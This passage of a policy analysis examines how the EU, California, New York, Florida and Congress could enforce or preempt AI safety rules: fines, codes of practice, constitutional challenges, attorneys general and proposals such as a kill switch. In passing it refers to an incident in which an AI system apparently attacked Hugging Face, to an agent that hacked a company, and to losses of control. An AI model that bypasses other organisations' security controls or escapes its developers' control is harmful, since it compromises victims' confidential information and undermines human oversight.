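Nearly all the leading developers are American, so the US government would probably see an early fine under the AI Act as another attack on American business. Its complaint would still be weaker than it was over X, where it could present the dispute as one about free speech. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a common legal basis for retaliation, covers foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory. The government would have difficulty calling a European fine over the Hugging Face attack discriminatory when California has sued OpenAI over the same attack and 15 Republican attorneys general have threatened the company with legal action. That may not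 restrain Trump, who has dismissed calls for slower AI development as a "conspiracy", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

### Leniency for companies that signed the code

The first 26 signatories of the code of practice included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the Commission offered a "grace period" as an incentive to sign. The AI Office promised that for the first year, until the power to fine began, it would not treat signatories as lawbreakers merely because they had not yet carried out every commitment.

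Signing still has advantages beyond the weight the Commission gives a company's commitments when it sets a fine. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that companies outside the code might face closer scrutiny. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it makes the same promise for a separate code on labelling AI-generated material in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

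This approach is lenient only towards companies that keep their commitments. The code replaces some of the Act's vague standards with precise ones, such as a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It is easier to prove that a company missed a deadline than that it acted with "undue delay". The Commission therefore has a clearer test to apply to OpenAI than to Meta, although Wharton expects regulators and courts to measure companies like Meta against the code anyway.

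The AI Office's preference for dialogue is a more serious reason to expect restraint, because the office has not published a test for when dialogue has failed. A provider could prolong the talks for months by making small concessions. Because the talks are confidential, neither Parliament nor the public could tell whether the office was being patient or was afraid to use its powers.

### Pressure to simplify the AI Act

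European companies have lobbied against the Act too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules, and that pause became part of the Digital Omnibus.

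The Omnibus left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged, as Wilson Sonsini points out, although a developer could conclude that the Commission's promises to enforce the Act are also negotiable. The Omnibus loosened parts of the law but also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026 according to the European Commission, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Weakening Article 101 would require a new proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the member states, and that agreement would be harder to get after the incidents of 2026.

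The Commission answers its doubters by saying that the rules are fully in force. It announced in August that the AI Office "can now enforce" them (European Commission), and says that the office has built the structures and skills to do so. After Regnier's September warning to developers, the Austrian newspaper Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) said that Brussels was getting serious. The formal requests for information that the Commission sent in August support its claim to some extent, but sending them did not require it to confront Washington.

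### Collecting a fine from an American company

The Commission can enforce a fine through the national courts of every member state, but probably not in the United States. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and the uniform law that most US states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines. The Commission would have to collect from assets in Europe, such as a subsidiary's bank accounts or money that European customers owe the company.

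Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of about €90 million, but it has no office in the EU and has refused to accept their authority. The leading AI developers have European subsidiaries and many paying customers, so they would probably pay a fine, or provide a bank guarantee during an appeal, as other large technology companies have done.

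The Commission's leverage is therefore weakest over a developer that does little business in Europe or is prepared to leave. Such a developer could ignore a recall as well as a fine.

Losing at the Court of Justice is a real but more ordinary risk. Within eight days in September 2024, the EU courts upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google over its shopping service and annulled a €1.5 billion fine over its advertising contracts. The Commission continued to bring large cases after both rulings.

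### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order intended to replace "50 discordant" state rules with one light national standard. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and other federal agencies to look for grounds to override them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the government might also withhold federal money from states that enforce their AI laws. The Governor of California condemned the order in a statement titled *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025).

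The order did not suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using authority Congress has given it, can override a state law. Otherwise, the government must persuade a court that the law is invalid.

The task force has so far concentrated on a different kind of law. Trump's order singles out only one state statute, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging it. As of early December, the department is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no court is known to have blocked either. The RAISE Act could still face a challenge when it takes effect in New York in January.

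SB 53 also has few obvious private challengers left, because Anthropic supported it and OpenAI now wants it strengthened. A developer could still argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional if an attorney general sought a penalty.

### Interstate commerce and compelled speech

The first of two constitutional arguments against both statutes is that they burden trade between states. The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that commerce excessively. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the argument against New York's statute would be that a developer has one way of managing its model, so the state's rules would in effect govern the model worldwide.

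*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives the states a strong defense. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat local and out-of-state developers alike. New York also copied most of California's text, which weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state laws. A company that meets New York's shorter reporting deadline also meets California's.

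The other argument concerns free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and both laws make companies publish documents. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court held that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject. The ruling has not deterred the state from legislating in the area. In September 2026 Newsom signed a similar but stricter replacement for the act, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

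States may, however, require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as the burden is reasonable. Most of what SB 53 requires fits that description, including which tests a company ran, who checked them and what incidents occurred. xAI challenged another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, on similar grounds. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued.

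The duty to assess catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than incident reporting, because it requires judgement about a disputed question. A court might strike down that duty and uphold incident reporting. The ban on misleading statements would probably be safest, since the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims. California and New York are in different federal appeals circuits, so nearly identical duties could be upheld in one state and struck down in the other.

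### What Congress might change

Congress could settle much of this by passing a law that expressly overrides state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a more limited draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would almost certainly cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

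Three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither these three nor the earlier proposal is law.

| Proposal | Main federal rule | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 House draft | Large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks | Blocks laws targeting model development for three years |
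| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | New regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Federal approval before release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The industry's position makes the outcome harder to predict. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. But OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither position settles whether a federal law should replace the state ones, and a company could sincerely want tougher federal rules partly to stop dealing with several attorneys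 general.

### Why consumer law is harder to displace

A ban on laws "targeting" AI development would probably not block a statute against deceptive business practices, because that statute covers every business. To protect OpenAI from California's suit, Congress would have to exempt AI companies from rules that apply to everyone else. Few members would want to defend a vote that let a company mislead its customers. Trump's order calls for a national law that would leave state child-safety protections in place, and much of Florida's case is about children.

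Courts also presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas states have traditionally policed, such as fraud and public safety, unless Congress made that clear. The argument about a patchwork of state rules is weaker as well, because companies have always had to avoid deceiving people in all 50 states.

Federal law can stop state attorneys general from using their consumer laws. When Congress deregulated airlines, it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" fares, routes or services. Attorneys general later tried to use their consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements, and the Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). A federal AI statute with equally broad wording could stop them from using those laws against AI companies.

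The remedy a state seeks may also affect whether its case survives. Seeking penalties for a false claim about safety is ordinary consumer protection enforcement. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails looks much more like regulation of AI development, and OpenAI could argue that a law like the June draft blocks that request, whichever statute Florida cites.

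### Who gains from bringing a case

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general go on to run for governor or the Senate. Suing a rich and widely distrusted company is good publicity. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI five months before the state's 2026 attorney general election. California's Democratic attorney general sued 13 days after his state's election, but his office still announced the suit under the slogan *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

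Attorneys general in both parties also want to keep their powers. In May 2025, 40 of them wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed ten-year ban. Republican attorneys general have continued to pursue AI companies even though a Republican president wants the states to stand back.

California has an economic reason for restraint, similar to the EU's concern about trade. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. But keeping them there is mainly the governor's concern. Voters elect the attorney general separately, and the governor cannot fire him for suing one of these companies.

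The Commission does not separate enforcement from trade policy. The commissioners adopt decisions collectively, so the people who approve a fine on OpenAI are also responsible for Europe's trade with the United States, as the Google advertising case showed. They do not face voters directly, and the money from a fine goes into the general EU budget. The European Parliament can press them to act, but carmakers and steel producers facing American tariffs can press them just as hard not to.

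Political incentives make the states readier to sue, but they also influence which cases the states choose. A chatbot that harmed a teenager or an agent that hacked a company will attract attention, but a prosecutor with limited staff has little to gain from pursuing $1 million over a missing quarterly risk summary that the public will not notice. The unresolved complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with this. Staff at the AI Office review such documents as part of their regular work, so the office is more likely to notice routine failures, even if the Commission is slower to punish those failures.

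### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI called for a tougher SB 53 on 21 August 2026, ten days before the end of California's legislative session. It proposed monitoring unreleased models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information (The Next Web). That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The request reversed a position taken a year earlier, when Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described this as a request for a free pass to ignore the state's regulations. SB 53 as enacted does not accept the code as a substitute, so a company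 that complies with the code can still owe a penalty in California. By July 2026 OpenAI was promoting what Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards that later become a national standard.

Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that extra monitoring costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be needed. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold weakens this objection because it exempts small developers from the law's main duties. The companies most affected would be OpenAI's large competitors, and OpenAI would like them to bear the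 costs that it says its own new safeguards have imposed.

The legislature did not amend SB 53 before it adjourned. On its last day it approved SB 813, the framework for independent assessors, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405, the auditor register. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of a separate Californian regime, according to a Xinhua report. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor, and the ban on unregistered auditors does not begin until 2029.

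On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to study four changes to state law within two months: assessors based inside the laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that includes losses of control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) covered the resulting recommendations in November. According to *Newsom*, on the campaign site AI Special Session, the recommendations include a standby power to limit the use of AI to automate AI research. The campaign wants the limit to apply at once, which the state's report explicitly advised against.

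Newsom, whose term ends in early January, said in late November that he was "ready to go" on a special legislative session but needed legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The type of session affects how soon an attorney general could use any new powers. A law passed in a special session can take effect 91 days after the session ends. An ordinary bill passed in 2027, such as AB 1, would normally take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to speed it up.

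A stronger SB 53 would also face different legal risks. Rules on testing and shutdown regulate a company's conduct, so they are less open to the compelled-speech argument than a duty to publish opinions about risk. But they would interfere more with how a developer operates nationwide, which would strengthen the interstate-commerce argument and give Congress more reason to intervene.
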